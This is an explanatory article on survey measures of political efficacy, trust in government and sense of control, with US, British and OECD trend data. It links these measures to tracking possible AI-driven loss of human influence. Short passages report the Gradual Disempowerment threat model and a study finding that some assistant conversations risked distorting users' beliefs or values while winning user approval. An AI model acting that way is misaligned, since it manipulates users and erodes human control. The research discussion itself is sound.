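# Surveys of Perceived Agency, Political Efficacy and Sense of Control

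## What do surveys of felt influence and control measure?

Since the early 1950s, researchers have surveyed people about how much say they have in government, how much they trust it and how much control they have over their own lives. Political scientists use the term *political efficacy* for the belief that taking part in politics can succeed. Psychologists and sociologists have their own scales for control over life and work, and pollsters have recently added questions about personal data and artificial intelligence. The answers record *felt influence*, meaning how much say or control a person reports having. Some researchers who study the risks of AI expect it to reduce human influence over governments, markets and culture, and they want ways to track the loss, for which survey answers are an obvious candidate.

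Surveys of felt influence and control measure different things depending on the question. Suppose a hospital billing clerk in Ohio agrees that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does", but thinks she can "trust the government in Washington to do what is right" most of the time. She also thinks she has a good deal of control over what happens in her life. Asked how much control she has over whether AI plays a part in her life, she picks "not too much". Her answers concern four different things, so they can differ without being inconsistent. Both political questions are old. *1987 Pilot Study* (Craig, Niemi and Shingles, 1988) recommended keeping them in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. The AI question comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025).

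### Efficacy and trust

When the clerk says that people like her have no say, she is reporting low *external efficacy*, which means she does not believe that government responds to people like her. Her answer doesn't show what she thinks of her own abilities. She may follow politics closely and think she could do as good a job in office as most people, yet still believe that nobody in Washington is listening. Researchers need separate questions to measure *internal efficacy*, the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it. They might ask, for example, whether she considers herself well qualified to participate. Shingles (1987), in *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, distinguishes the two by whether a person attributes success or failure to herself or to the people and institutions around her.

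Researchers who did not clearly separate internal from external efficacy got contradictory results. An American election survey of 1968 appeared to show that white respondents had more internal efficacy than black respondents, while another organisation's survey a year earlier showed the reverse. Shingles argues that the election survey's questions, which analysts had read as measures of internal efficacy, measured external efficacy. ANES added four new questions on internal efficacy in 1988. *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) found that these questions measure a single attitude, distinct from external efficacy and trust. Each question offers five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the scores add up to a total between 0 and 16, according to EMERGE's *Internal Political Efficacy Scale*, an entry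 in an online collection of survey measures.

*Political trust* is the expectation that government or an institution will act as it should. Shingles follows the sociologist William Gamson in distinguishing it from efficacy. A trusting person expects good results whether or not citizens take part, while an efficacious person thinks that taking part changes the results. So the clerk can trust Washington and have no say in it. Conversely, a campaigner may think that most politicians are dishonest but that fear of losing elections makes them behave. Her distrust then gives her a reason to act, and her sense of efficacy gives her the confidence to do so.

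Actual answers don't separate this neatly, and Shingles gives two reasons. Many people may never have drawn these distinctions, and "one cannot measure that which does not exist". The attitudes also influence each other, since somebody who thinks elections work is likely to conclude that the people in office have to listen. The designers of the 1987 questions disagreed about how many attitudes they had measured. Shingles saw five in the data, while Craig and Niemi saw four because they could not separate the belief that current officeholders respond to the public from trust in those officeholders. Craig and Niemi also suspected that some respondents were giving the same answer to one agree-or-disagree statement after another.

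### Control over one's own life

The clerk's third answer is more about psychology than politics. *Locus of control* is a belief about whether outcomes depend on a person's own actions (internal) or on luck and powerful others (external). *Mastery* is the sense of controlling the forces that affect one's own life, and researchers measure it with a short scale. People with an internal locus of control usually have a strong sense of mastery too, but not always. A man with a sick child and two jobs may believe that effort brings results and still feel that he can't control his own week. Locus of control is the broader idea, and the clerk's answer is closer to mastery.

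*Sense of agency* is narrower still, meaning the experience of causing an action and its effects, as when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. Opinion surveys rarely measure it, though discussions of technology often use the phrase much more loosely. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers. They found researchers using "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably for the feeling of having caused something, material influence over a situation, and the feeling that results fit one's values. Few of the papers gave a specific definition.

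Answers to broad questions about power are also hard to interpret. Some studies of poverty ask people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder, with the completely powerless at the bottom and those with "a lot of power and rights" at the top. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, points out that the researcher cannot tell whether a respondent was thinking of her husband, her boss or her government, or roughly averaging all three. A woman may run her household but have no chance of paid work. When the clerk reports a good deal of control over her life, she is probably thinking of home, money and friends, and her answer about AI doesn't show how much control she feels over any of these.

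Interviews with heavy users of AI show that one person can report growing influence in one domain and no change in another, depending on what the interviewer asks about. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Most felt that chatbots made them better at writing emails, thinking clearly and handling difficult conversations. They generally did not feel any better able to shape the labour market, government or the technology itself. One German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about where AI was taking society. The group was small, unrepresentative and recruited for a study that Google funded, so the findings don't show how common this pattern is.

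Pew's AI question asks how much control people feel they have over *whether* AI is used in their lives, which doesn't exactly match any of the older constructs. In June 2025, 40% of American adults answered "not too much" and 17% "none", according to Pew Research Center (2025). Pew then asks whether people would like more control over *how* AI is used in their lives.

### Felt and actual influence

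All these are reports of how things seem to the respondent. *Actual influence* is how much outcomes would differ if the person, or people like them, wanted or did something else. The definition includes "people like them" because one voter almost never changes a national election, but a million voters who want the same thing may. Political scientists investigate actual influence by studying *policy responsiveness*, the degree to which policy follows what the public, or a group within it, wants.

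A person can have actual influence over a decision without making it herself. Alkire builds on a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen between control, where a person makes the choice herself, and effective power, where things go "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it", whoever makes the choice. A patient who leaves the details of an operation to a surgeon gives up control but keeps much of her effective power, provided the surgeon would have stopped if she had said no. Most surveys ask about control, so a low answer may come from someone who has happily delegated a decision. Alkire reports a remedy from earlier work on empowerment, which is to ask people who do not make a decision whether they could if they wished.

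Felt and actual influence can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | High actual influence | Low actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt influence** | A resident speaks against a parking charge at a town meeting of sixty voters, and it fails by three votes. | Staff fill in a consultation on an office move and feel heard. Management signed the lease a month earlier. |
| **Low felt influence** | Bus passengers think the company ignores them. Its planners add and cut services according to how many people board. | A foreign resident without a vote thinks the council takes no account of people in his position, and he is right. |

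The town-meeting voter and the foreign resident would describe their influence accurately in a survey, while the office staff would overstate theirs and the bus passengers would understate theirs. If AI put many people in the office staff's position, surveys would show contentment even as people lost influence. Surveys would also wrongly suggest a loss of influence if AI made people gloomy about powers they still had.

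There is some evidence that AI use can produce the first kind of mismatch on a small scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare; the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, so these ratings, which are a kind of self-report, were a poor warning of risk. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the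 potential for harm, since they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user went on to do. Acting against one's values is also not quite the same as losing influence over outcomes.

### Gradual disempowerment

The interest in tracking influence owes much to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their hypothesis is that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, with no moment at which machines seize power. The argument has six steps:

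1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought to run at all.
3. As AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of hold weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
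5. Trouble spreads between systems, since economic power shapes politics and culture and they shape it in turn.
6. The end point could be a permanent loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if no one ever intended it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

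The second step is difficult for surveys to measure. Influence that comes from being needed is the same kind that the bus passengers have. A government that depends on taxes from wages has reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, but few workers would describe this as having a say. If the hypothesis is right, people never reported having some of the influence that is most at risk, so losing it might not change their survey answers. Rising prosperity could also hide the loss, because comfortable people have little reason to ask who is making the decisions.

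Self-reports are still useful because adding a question to an existing survey costs little, some records go back decades, and the answers come from the people whose influence is in question. ANES, for example, publishes trends in American opinion from 1948 onwards and provides its data for free. The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose for tracking disempowerment do not include a survey of felt influence, but the alternatives have problems of their own. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that figures on AI adoption do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If every programmer has AI write all the code, adoption is 100% whether the programmers are directing the work or approving it without checking. Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved and tests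 in which human overseers are sent cases they ought to reject. He also lists self-report as one sign of disempowerment among several. That seems right, because people can misjudge their position and can also adjust to it. An *adaptive preference* is a want or standard that has shrunk to fit what a person can get, and someone whose idea of "enough say" has shrunk will keep reporting that they have enough.

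### Samples, errors and broken series

A survey result also depends on who answered. In a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random across the United States, which gives nearly all adults a chance of selection. It then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample resembles the adult population in education, race, party and other respects. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, usually for pay. It costs far less, but nobody knows each person's chance of being in it, and some of the volunteers may now be AI programs. People who sign up to give their opinions may also differ from those who think their opinions don't matter.

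*Sampling error* is the difference between a sample and the population that arises from the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In a survey of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points. The margin for a change between two such surveys is wider, about 4.4 points, so a two-point fall in felt influence from one year to the next may not reflect a real change. Weighting usually widens these margins. A bigger sample narrows them, but it doesn't correct the errors caused by a bad question or a skewed pool of volunteers.

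*Reliability* means consistency. The same person gives much the same answer to a reliable question a week later, and reliable items in a scale agree with one another. *Validity* is harder to achieve, because the question must measure what the researcher says it measures. Shingles judged the 1987 items partly by whether they grouped together statistically and apart from items on other attitudes, and partly by whether they predicted behaviour such as campaigning. A scale can be reliable but invalid. A common cause is the agree-or-disagree format, since some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. This habit makes them look powerless on the "no say" statement but confident on "I consider myself well-qualified to participate in politics". To compare groups or years, researchers also need *measurement invariance*, which means that a question works the same way in each.

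A long series is valuable only while its question stays the same, and the questions have often changed. From 1952, ANES let people agree or disagree with the "no say" statement, and in 1988 it added "neither agree nor disagree". The General Social Survey, another long-running American study, offers five answers, as the blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021) notes. If opinion splits evenly and a tenth of each side moves to the new middle option, agreement falls from 50% to 45% without anyone changing their mind. The wording of the companion item on whether officials care has also changed. *Public Offices Don’t Care*, a web page that charts the answers, gives the older version as "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think". In 1990, and again from 1994 on, interviewers read out the blunter "Public officials don't care much what people like me think". An analyst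 who plots all the years as one line cannot be sure which changes reflect public opinion and which reflect the question.

A change of *mode*, such as a move from telephone to web, can similarly distort a trend. In September 2019 Pew asked both an online and a telephone sample to choose between the statements that government is almost always wasteful and that it often does a better job than people give it credit for. Pew Research Center (2024) reports that 2% of the online sample gave no answer, while 6% of the telephone sample said both, neither or don't know, or refused. The more favorable statement was chosen by 42% online and 39% by telephone. Joining the old telephone series to the new online one would have shown an apparent three-point rise in favorable views of government within a single month. For its 2024 election study, ANES (2025) lists separate weights for a face-to-face sample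 and a web sample, so analysts can check whether a shift appears in both.

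## Do people think government listens to them?

Most people don't think government listens to them. In 33 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, an average of 31% of people think their political system lets people like them have a say (OECD, *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government*, 2026). But in the same survey, 68% thought that voting has a moderate or significant influence on what government does. Americans felt far more listened to in the 1950s than they do today, and British discontent with politics has grown for half a century.

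### Four statements from 1952

The questions behind the longest series date from 1952, when Angus Campbell and others at the University of Michigan ran one of the election surveys that grew into ANES. They asked Americans to agree or disagree with four statements, which Arzheimer (2008), in *Political Efficacy*, reprints. In paraphrase:

1. Public officials don't care much what people like me think.
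2. Voting is the only way people like me can have a say in running the country.
3. People like me have no say in what the government does.
4. Politics sometimes seems too complicated for a person like me to understand.

Agreeing with any of the statements counts as a sign of low efficacy. The researchers had no theory behind the list and picked statements that seemed interesting in the politics of the day. Two years later, Campbell, Gurin and Miller defined efficacy as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" on politics, and that doing one's civic duties is therefore worthwhile. They expected well-off people to feel more influential than poor people, and expected that feeling to be accurate. They also expected people who felt influential to vote more, and many later election studies found that they do.

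In 1959 Robert Lane pointed out that the first and third statements describe the political system (external efficacy), while the second and fourth describe the respondent's own abilities (internal efficacy). George Balch confirmed this split with survey data in 1974. Researchers still disagree about how distinct the two are. Arzheimer calls them separate but closely related, while the European Social Survey (2023) cites later work that found them highly distinct. The voting statement fits awkwardly in either group. Someone who agrees with it may be sure of her own abilities but think that petitions and letters are useless, which is a judgment about the system. From 1956 on, ANES regularly repeated only the other three statements.

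The 1987 pilot study tried to replace these imprecise questions. Shingles analysed 346 people's answers to 37 questions and divided external efficacy further into two types. *Regime-based* efficacy is the belief that the rules give citizens a way to influence government, for example that there are many legal ways to do so. *Incumbent-based* efficacy is the belief that the people now in office will respond. Someone who thinks that elections work, but that candidates want people's votes and have no interest in their opinions, has regime-based efficacy but not incumbent-based efficacy. Only one of the fifteen questions that Shingles recommended for the 1988 survey was a traditional ANES question.

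In 1988 ANES adopted new questions on internal efficacy but kept the old statements for external efficacy, and it now publishes both "no say" and "officials don't care" as trends from 1952 to 2024. The long record therefore relies on questions that its own designers had found inadequate. Keeping them was probably still the right choice, because better questions would have had no answers from earlier decades to compare with.

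The European Social Survey defines external efficacy as belief in the responsiveness of the political system. This definition conflates two ideas that Esaiasson, Kölln and Turper (2015), in *External efficacy and perceived responsiveness*, call similar but distinct. Perceived responsiveness is the belief that representatives are sensitive to citizens' wishes between elections, whereas efficacy in Campbell's sense is about what citizens can achieve by acting. A dairy farmer may think her member of parliament follows farm opinion closely because the seat depends on it, but also think that a letter from her would change nothing. The usual American index combines the item "officials don't care", which is closer to perceived responsiveness, with "no say", which is closer to efficacy.

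### The American series

Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, follow that index up to the latest presidential election. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more external efficacy. The average was 67.8 in 1952, 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024. Since an uptick in the 1990s it has fallen steadily. Between 2000 and 2024 it lost about a point a year, more than twice the average pace of the previous half-century. (The index is an average score, so 22 doesn't mean that 22% of Americans feel heard.)

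Pew Research Center asks Americans a similar question, whether most elected officials care what people like them think. In 1994, 33% agreed that they do. Agreement rose to 44% in 2002, amid the goodwill towards government that followed the September 11 attacks, and was back at 34% in 2007. In July 2023, 85% said that most elected officials don't care. Pew had moved from telephone to online interviews by then, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Still, the 2002 rise shows that agreement can recover, at least for a while.

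Turnout in US presidential elections fell during the early part of the decline. Using surveys from eight presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, Abramson and Aldrich attributed between two-thirds and seven-tenths of the fall in turnout after 1960 to weaker party loyalty and lower external efficacy combined. In 1976 Michael Robinson blamed political television for the falling efficacy, an idea known as "videomalaise" that researchers still dispute. Arzheimer notes, however, that some theorists of democracy thought high participation could overload a government, and that the most stable public would be one that believes government responds but doubts its own competence.

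Changes in the survey have added noise to the series. ANES (2026) warns in its codebook that moving a question within the interview can have an unknown and possibly large effect. The "no say" question has moved, and its codebook entry, *Do People Like R Have No Say* (R stands for "respondent"), notes that the order of the efficacy questions may vary from year to year and that in 1988 it varied between versions of the same questionnaire. In 1966 interviewers offered four degrees of agreement and disagreement, which ANES later merged into two. In 1996 they asked the question both before and after the election, and the combined file uses the pre-election answers.

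None of this seems enough to cause a fall from 68 to 22. The "neither agree nor disagree" option, added in 1988, probably works in the other direction, because it pulls a low average up towards 50 if it counts as halfway on the index. The blunter version of the "officials don't care" statement can't explain the recent decline either, because *Public Offices Don’t Care* shows it in use in every wave since 1994.

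A more serious worry is that ANES added web interviews in 2012. It leaves that year's web answers out of its published trends because they differed so much from the face-to-face ones. But Druckman and colleagues also plotted the face-to-face interviews alone and found the same general trend.

Fewer people now agree to take part in surveys. The ANES response rate fell from 61% in 2000 to 33% for face-to-face interviews in 2024. A low response rate biases the results if people who refuse think differently from those who accept, and there are signs that they do. Trump supporters are less likely to accept an invitation to a probability survey, and the ANES estimate of the 2024 presidential vote was off by about 5.7 percentage points. Druckman and colleagues suggest that people who refuse may also have less trust in institutions. If they also feel less listened to, the share of people who think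 government listens to them has fallen more than surveys show.

The 1952 score may also be a poor standard of what is normal, since Druckman and colleagues caution that the second half of the twentieth century may have been an unusually good period. But Americans haven't become equally gloomy about everything. When asked to place their family income on a five-point scale from far below to far above average, they gave the same mean answer in 2024 as in 1972. Their happiness and financial satisfaction have fallen since 2018, but by far less than their external efficacy has fallen since 2000.

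### Who lost confidence

*I don't make the rules, part 2* reports that college graduates were once very sure they had a say, with more than 90% rejecting the "no say" statement in the early surveys. The post compares groups by their odds, meaning the number who disagree for each person who agrees, because percentages are misleading when a group starts close to 100%. A fall from 90% to 80% cuts the odds from 9 to 4, while a fall from 60% to 50%, also ten points, cuts them only from 1.5 to 1.

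By this measure, both graduates and non-graduates lost confidence between 1952 and 2016, and graduates appear to have lost it faster. The gap between them was widest in 1952 and 1956, then stayed roughly level for decades and seems to have narrowed in 2012 and 2016. This fits poorly with the common picture of a satisfied educated class and a despairing working class. It also raises a question about Campbell's assumption that high-status people were right to feel more influential. Graduates may have lost influence since the 1950s or overrated it then, and their answers are consistent with both explanations.

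Black Americans and Democrats long had lower external efficacy than white Americans and Republicans, but Druckman and colleagues find no such differences in the most recent data. The national average has also fallen sharply, so these groups now have similarly low efficacy. Men and women don't differ on the index, although women report less confidence in their own understanding of politics.

### Britain

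British pollsters have asked about having a say much less often. To get a long series, *The Decline in Diffuse Support for National Politics* (Jennings, Clarke and colleagues, 2017) combines 37 questions about politicians, parliament and government, which pollsters asked 295 times in total between 1944 and 2016. The method compares answers only with answers to the same question in other years. If 40% give a negative answer to one question in 1990 and 44% do so in 1995, discontent on that question has risen by a tenth. A second question asked in 1995 and 2000 can then extend the series to 2000. The method combines these changes by estimating the trend that all the questions share.

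The resulting index of political discontent rises steadily from 1966 to 2016. There is too little data from before the mid-1960s for a reliable estimate. But Gallup asked in 1944 whether British politicians mainly served themselves, their party or the country, and Jennings and colleagues had YouGov repeat the question online in 2014.

| | 1944 | 1972 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out for themselves | 35% | 38% | 48% |
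| Best for their country | 36% | 28% | 10% |

During the Second World War, a third of the public already thought politicians were self-serving, but the share who believe politicians serve the country has fallen a great deal since then.

Most of the 37 questions are about honesty and self-interest, so the index is closer to political trust than to efficacy. It does include "people like me have no say", which has a correlation of 0.99 with the common trend, but that figure rests on only four readings between 1987 and 2001, and a close match is easy to get with so few. Several other questions have only two readings, which guarantees a perfect correlation, either positive or negative. The British evidence therefore supports a long rise in discontent, but is much weaker on whether people feel they have lost their say.

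Dissatisfaction with particular British governments rises and falls with events and elections, while discontent with politics in general has climbed slowly. Voting out unpopular governments has not restored voters' faith in the system. American researchers have linked growing distrust to the widening gap between the parties, but British parties moved closer together after the 1980s and discontent still rose, so that explanation can't account for both countries.

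### The OECD survey of 2025

The OECD's survey on trust in public institutions is much younger, with waves in 2021, 2023 and 2025, but it covers far more countries. The 2025 wave surveyed 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, mostly through online quota samples. In a quota sample, the pollster recruits volunteers until the sample matches the population on chosen traits such as sex. Druckman and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the pollster has chosen all the traits that matter for a given question. The OECD averages give each country equal weight, so Iceland counts as much as Mexico.

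To measure political voice, the survey has people rate from 0 to 10 how much the political system allows "people like you to have a say in what the government does". On average, 31% choose 6 or more, and 52% are at the low end. Switzerland, at 65%, is the only country where more than half feel they have a say. In the five candidate countries, the share ranges from 14% to 28%. The average has risen by about one percentage point since 2023, so the survey shows no sign of a recent decline like the one in the United States. Somewhat more people, about 40%, are confident in their own ability to take part (internal efficacy).

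The 2025 survey also included, for the first time, questions about how much influence various actions have on government when "people like you" take them. The table shows those answers beside the share of people who say they took each action in the past year.

| Action | Think it has moderate or significant influence | Did it in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in an election | 68% | 44% |
| Volunteering | 47% | 13% |
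| Running for or holding office | 45% | 2% |
| Petitions | 43% | 23% |
| Striking | 43% | 5% |
| Public consultations | 39% | 8% |
| Protesting | 37% | 9% |
| Contacting a politician | 35% | 10% |
| Town hall meetings | 35% | 7% |
| Boycotting products | 35% | 14% |
| Posting political content online | 32% | 15% |

That year, many people had no election to vote in. When asked about the last national election, 79% say they voted, though people tend to overreport voting.

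The survey then asked what stops people like the respondent from having a say, and respondents could choose several answers. The most common answer, at 40%, was that elected officials don't care what people like them want. The next most common were not knowing enough about how to engage with government (29%), having no opportunity to talk to officials (28%) and not knowing enough about what government does (27%). Around a fifth of respondents chose each of lack of time, lack of money and distance from where decisions happen. Only 13% saw no barriers.

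Women were more likely than men to say that officials don't care (44% to 36%), and people on low incomes were more likely to say so than people on high incomes (43% to 35%). Information seems to help less than one might hope. People who say they have too little of it follow more news than average, and highly educated people are more likely than others to say they don't know how to engage with policymaking. They may be more aware of what they are missing.

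### Why voters feel unheard

Since 68% of respondents think voting has influence and 52% feel they have little say, at least a fifth must have given both answers. The samples may be skewed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the same people answered both questions.

The OECD concludes that voting is no longer enough for citizens to feel heard and that they need other ways to take part. But the evidence doesn't show that voting was ever enough. The question about the influence of voting was new in 2025, so there are no earlier answers to compare, and people's sense of having a say has hardly changed since 2021.

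It is also unclear whether other ways of taking part would help. The Swiss vote in frequent referendums and feel the most heard, which fits the OECD's view. But in Ireland, 53% of respondents had signed a petition in the past year, 49% had contacted a politician and 23% had joined a public consultation, all far above the average, and a slight majority still say that elected officials don't care about people like them. Consultation is also frequent in Mexico, where people have the same complaint. Comparisons between countries can't settle the question, since people may take part more because they feel ignored, but they give little reason to expect that more consultations would be enough.

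Part of the gap comes from how the questions are worded and how the answers are counted. The voting question is about what an action *can* do, and its definition of significant influence is generous, since "serious consideration by decision makers" is enough. Of the 68%, 28 points are people who chose only "moderate". The other question is about what the system allows, and people who place themselves at the exact midpoint don't count as having a say. Someone who thinks she has a middling amount of influence could answer "moderate" to the first and 5 to the second. She would then be counted among those who think voting has influence but not among those who think they have a say, even though her answers are consistent. If only "significant" counts, the comparison is 40% against 31%. There is no strong reason to prefer that cut-off, but the size of the gap depends heavily on it.

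The rest may well reflect a real distinction, which Shingles's division of external efficacy describes well. People can believe that elections decide who governs and also that the winners stop listening afterwards. In 2015, Pew Research Center similarly found that 58% of Americans thought voting gave people like them some say in how government runs things, while 39% thought it didn't. So most people say they have some influence when the question ties it to voting. They doubt that anyone pays attention between elections, as their most common explanation in the OECD survey, uncaring officials, also suggests. Supporters of the losing side have another reason to feel this way.

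The OECD questions barely cover the possibility that officials might care but be unable to act, because power lies with markets, courts or other governments. *External Efficacy and Political Participation Revisited* (de Moor, 2015) argues that research on participation has concentrated on whether people think the state is *willing* to respond and has neglected whether they think it is *able* to. The barriers the OECD discusses are officials' attitudes, access to officials, and citizens' own time, money and knowledge. Someone who thinks her government is well-meaning but powerless has no obvious answer to choose. This omission is serious for anyone using these surveys to look for a loss of human influence, because a government that cares about its citizens could still leave them without a say if it has itself lost control.

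The OECD also recommends that governments report back on how they used people's contributions and explain why they rejected some of them. Research by Esaiasson and colleagues supports this. They used a survey experiment and a real-world case to compare what happens when politicians listen to citizens, explain a decision, or follow majority opinion. Listening and explaining did more than following the majority to make people accept the decision, provided people believed that politicians had paid attention. Those who disliked the outcome found that hard to believe. If the same holds for the standard efficacy questions, a government could raise its scores by communicating better, without changing its decisions.

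## Does low trust in government mean people feel powerless?

Low trust in government often doesn't mean people feel powerless, although the two are loosely related. In 2015, about four in five Americans did not trust the government in Washington most of the time. Roughly 35% of them still believed both that voting gave them some say and that ordinary citizens could do a lot to influence the government if they made the effort, while 31% believed neither. These shares are derived from Pew Research Center's *Perceptions of the public's voice in government and politics*, in which 27% of people who held both beliefs trusted the government, compared with 17% of those who held one and 10% of those who held neither.

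### Trust in Washington since 1958

The standard American survey question about trust in government is how much of the time people think they can "trust the government in Washington to do what is right". Interviewers offer three answers: "just about always", "most of the time" and "only some of the time". They have traditionally recorded "never" only if the respondent volunteers it. Pollsters count the first two as trust.

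| Date | Trust the government | Background |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 73% | First reading |
| October 1964 | 77% | Before the escalation in Vietnam |
| December 1974 | 36% | After Watergate |
| October 1980 | 25% | Economic trouble |
| October 1984 | 44% | Recovery |
| June 1994 | 17% | Low point of the 1990s |
| October 2001 | 60% | Weeks after the September 11 attacks |
| October 2011 | 10% | Aftermath of the financial crisis |
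| September 2025 | 17% | Just before a government shutdown |

These figures come from *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), which combines polls by ANES, Pew, Gallup and several news organisations. In October 2008, 31% of respondents trusted the government in an ANES poll and 17% did in a CBS/New York Times poll, so a change of a few points between two polls is weak evidence that trust has changed.

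The wording is also vague. *Political Trust in a Cynical Age* (Citrin and Stoker 2018) points out that one respondent may have the president in mind and another Congress. In 2016 ANES switched to asking whether the government makes decisions "in a fair way", and added a middle option and an explicit "never". When ANES tried both versions side by side in 2008 and 2012, the new one produced about 6–7% fewer trusting answers. Citrin and Stoker call the switch a mistake because it broke the time series.

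Trust was also low in 2026. In May, 24% of registered voters told Napolitan News Service (2026) that they trust the federal government to do the right thing at least most of the time. In October, public ratings of each branch of government, and of how well the government handles domestic and international problems, were all at record lows in Gallup's polling, according to *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026).

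### What moves trust

Trust in government can rise and fall much faster than people's influence over it plausibly does. In CBS/New York Times polls, the share of Americans expressing trust rose from 25% in October 1990 to 47% in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, and was back down to 22% by October 1992. It rose again from 31% in January 2001 to 55% in October 2001, then fell to 38% by September 2002. In a crisis with a foreign cause, people look to the government for protection, and for a while they think better of it.

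Long wars lower trust in government. Trust fell during Vietnam and again after the invasion of Iraq. Scandals can lower it too. It dropped from 53% to 36% between 1972 and 1974, as Watergate unfolded. But not every scandal does so. Research that Citrin and Stoker review found that a scandal over the bank used by members of the House of Representatives damaged trust, but President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not.

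Trust also tends to follow the economy. It recovered in the mid-1980s and the late 1990s as conditions improved, but it did not recover after the 2008 financial crisis. One explanation is that voters notice a recession more than a recovery, so a government loses more trust in bad times than it regains in good times.

Trust in government also changes with which party holds the White House. Between May 2024, under President Biden, and September 2025, under President Trump, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. AP-NORC (2026) found a similar shift in trust in factual information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust in this information rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

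Druckman and colleagues found no gap between the parties in external efficacy in 2024, the latest year in their data, although the parties were 24 points apart on trust that year.

### Miller against Citrin

Scholars have disputed what low trust means since 1974, when Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin argued about it in the *American Political Science Review*. Miller's *Political Issues and Trust in Government* (1974) linked the fall in trust between 1964 and 1970 to racial integration and Vietnam. People with centrist views on these issues tended to trust the government, while those further to the left or right tended not to, because neither party offered the policies they wanted. If that is correct, a new president from the other party would not satisfy them, and their discontent could spread to the political system itself.

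Citrin (1974), in *Comment*, agreed that policy mattered but doubted that the discontent went so deep. Citrin argued that trusting the government "only some of the time" was hardly an extreme position. Many people who gave cynical answers were expressing dislike of the politicians in office, and others were repeating a fashionable complaint without wanting to replace the system of government. Citrin compared the government to a company with poor credit and wondered whether "one good season" or some new directors would be enough to restore it.

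Miller's reply, *Rejoinder to "Comment" by Jack Citrin* (1974), noted that the share of Americans who could not trust the government most of the time had doubled, from 22% in 1958 to 45% in 1972. The two also disagreed about a survey question on whether the form of government should change. Citrin had pointed out that particular groups of distrustful people did not want to change it, and Miller answered that distrust and a wish for change were strongly correlated across the whole sample. Both points can be true, since a strong correlation allows many exceptions.

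Miller also used three questions about whether parties, elections and members of Congress make the government pay attention to the public. These questions measure something close to external efficacy. Miller needed evidence beyond the trust question to show that people had lost confidence in the system.

Later evidence favours Citrin on the short-term movements. Trust wouldn't switch sides so quickly after an election if it mainly reflected a judgment of the constitution. Citrin and Stoker conclude that trust is closer to support for the current authorities than to support for the system. (Citrin is hardly a neutral judge of this debate, but the party figures bear the conclusion out.)

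The long decline is harder to explain as dislike of incumbents. The presidency has changed parties nine times since 1964, and trust has never returned even to its 1968 level of 62%. Supporters of the president's party have lost trust as well. In September 2025, under a Republican president, 26% of Republicans trusted the government. That was lower than the 36% of Democrats who trusted it in December 1974, also under a Republican president and four months after Nixon resigned. Gallup finds that independents' trust has fallen by more than 20 points since the 1970s for every branch of government and policy area it asks about. Republicans have also recently become more distrustful under Trump. In a Fox News poll of June 2026, reported by The Daily Beast, 63% of them said they did not trust the government, up from 48% a year earlier.

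This doesn't prove Miller right about the cause. Citrin and Stoker note that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to dissatisfaction with policy since then. Ritual cynicism could also explain part of the long decline, if speaking badly of the government has become more normal. How to restore trust depends on the cause. According to The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, a gap between policy and public opinion might call for major reforms, whereas if the economy is to blame, governments could just wait for it to grow.

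### Distrust as good sense

Some political scientists think low trust is partly a good sign. They describe "critical citizens" who support democracy but don't assume that politicians deserve the benefit of the doubt. Cook and Gronke (2004), in *The Skeptical American*, argue that survey researchers have mistaken this scepticism for cynicism or alienation. People answering one widely used question, for instance, can say they have very little confidence in an institution, but not that they expect it to mistreat them.

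The standard trust question has the same weakness, because its lowest option is "only some of the time". Napolitan News Service also offers "rarely or never". In May 2026, 43% of voters chose "only some of the time" and 31% chose "rarely or never", so sceptics outnumbered people who had more or less given up on the government.

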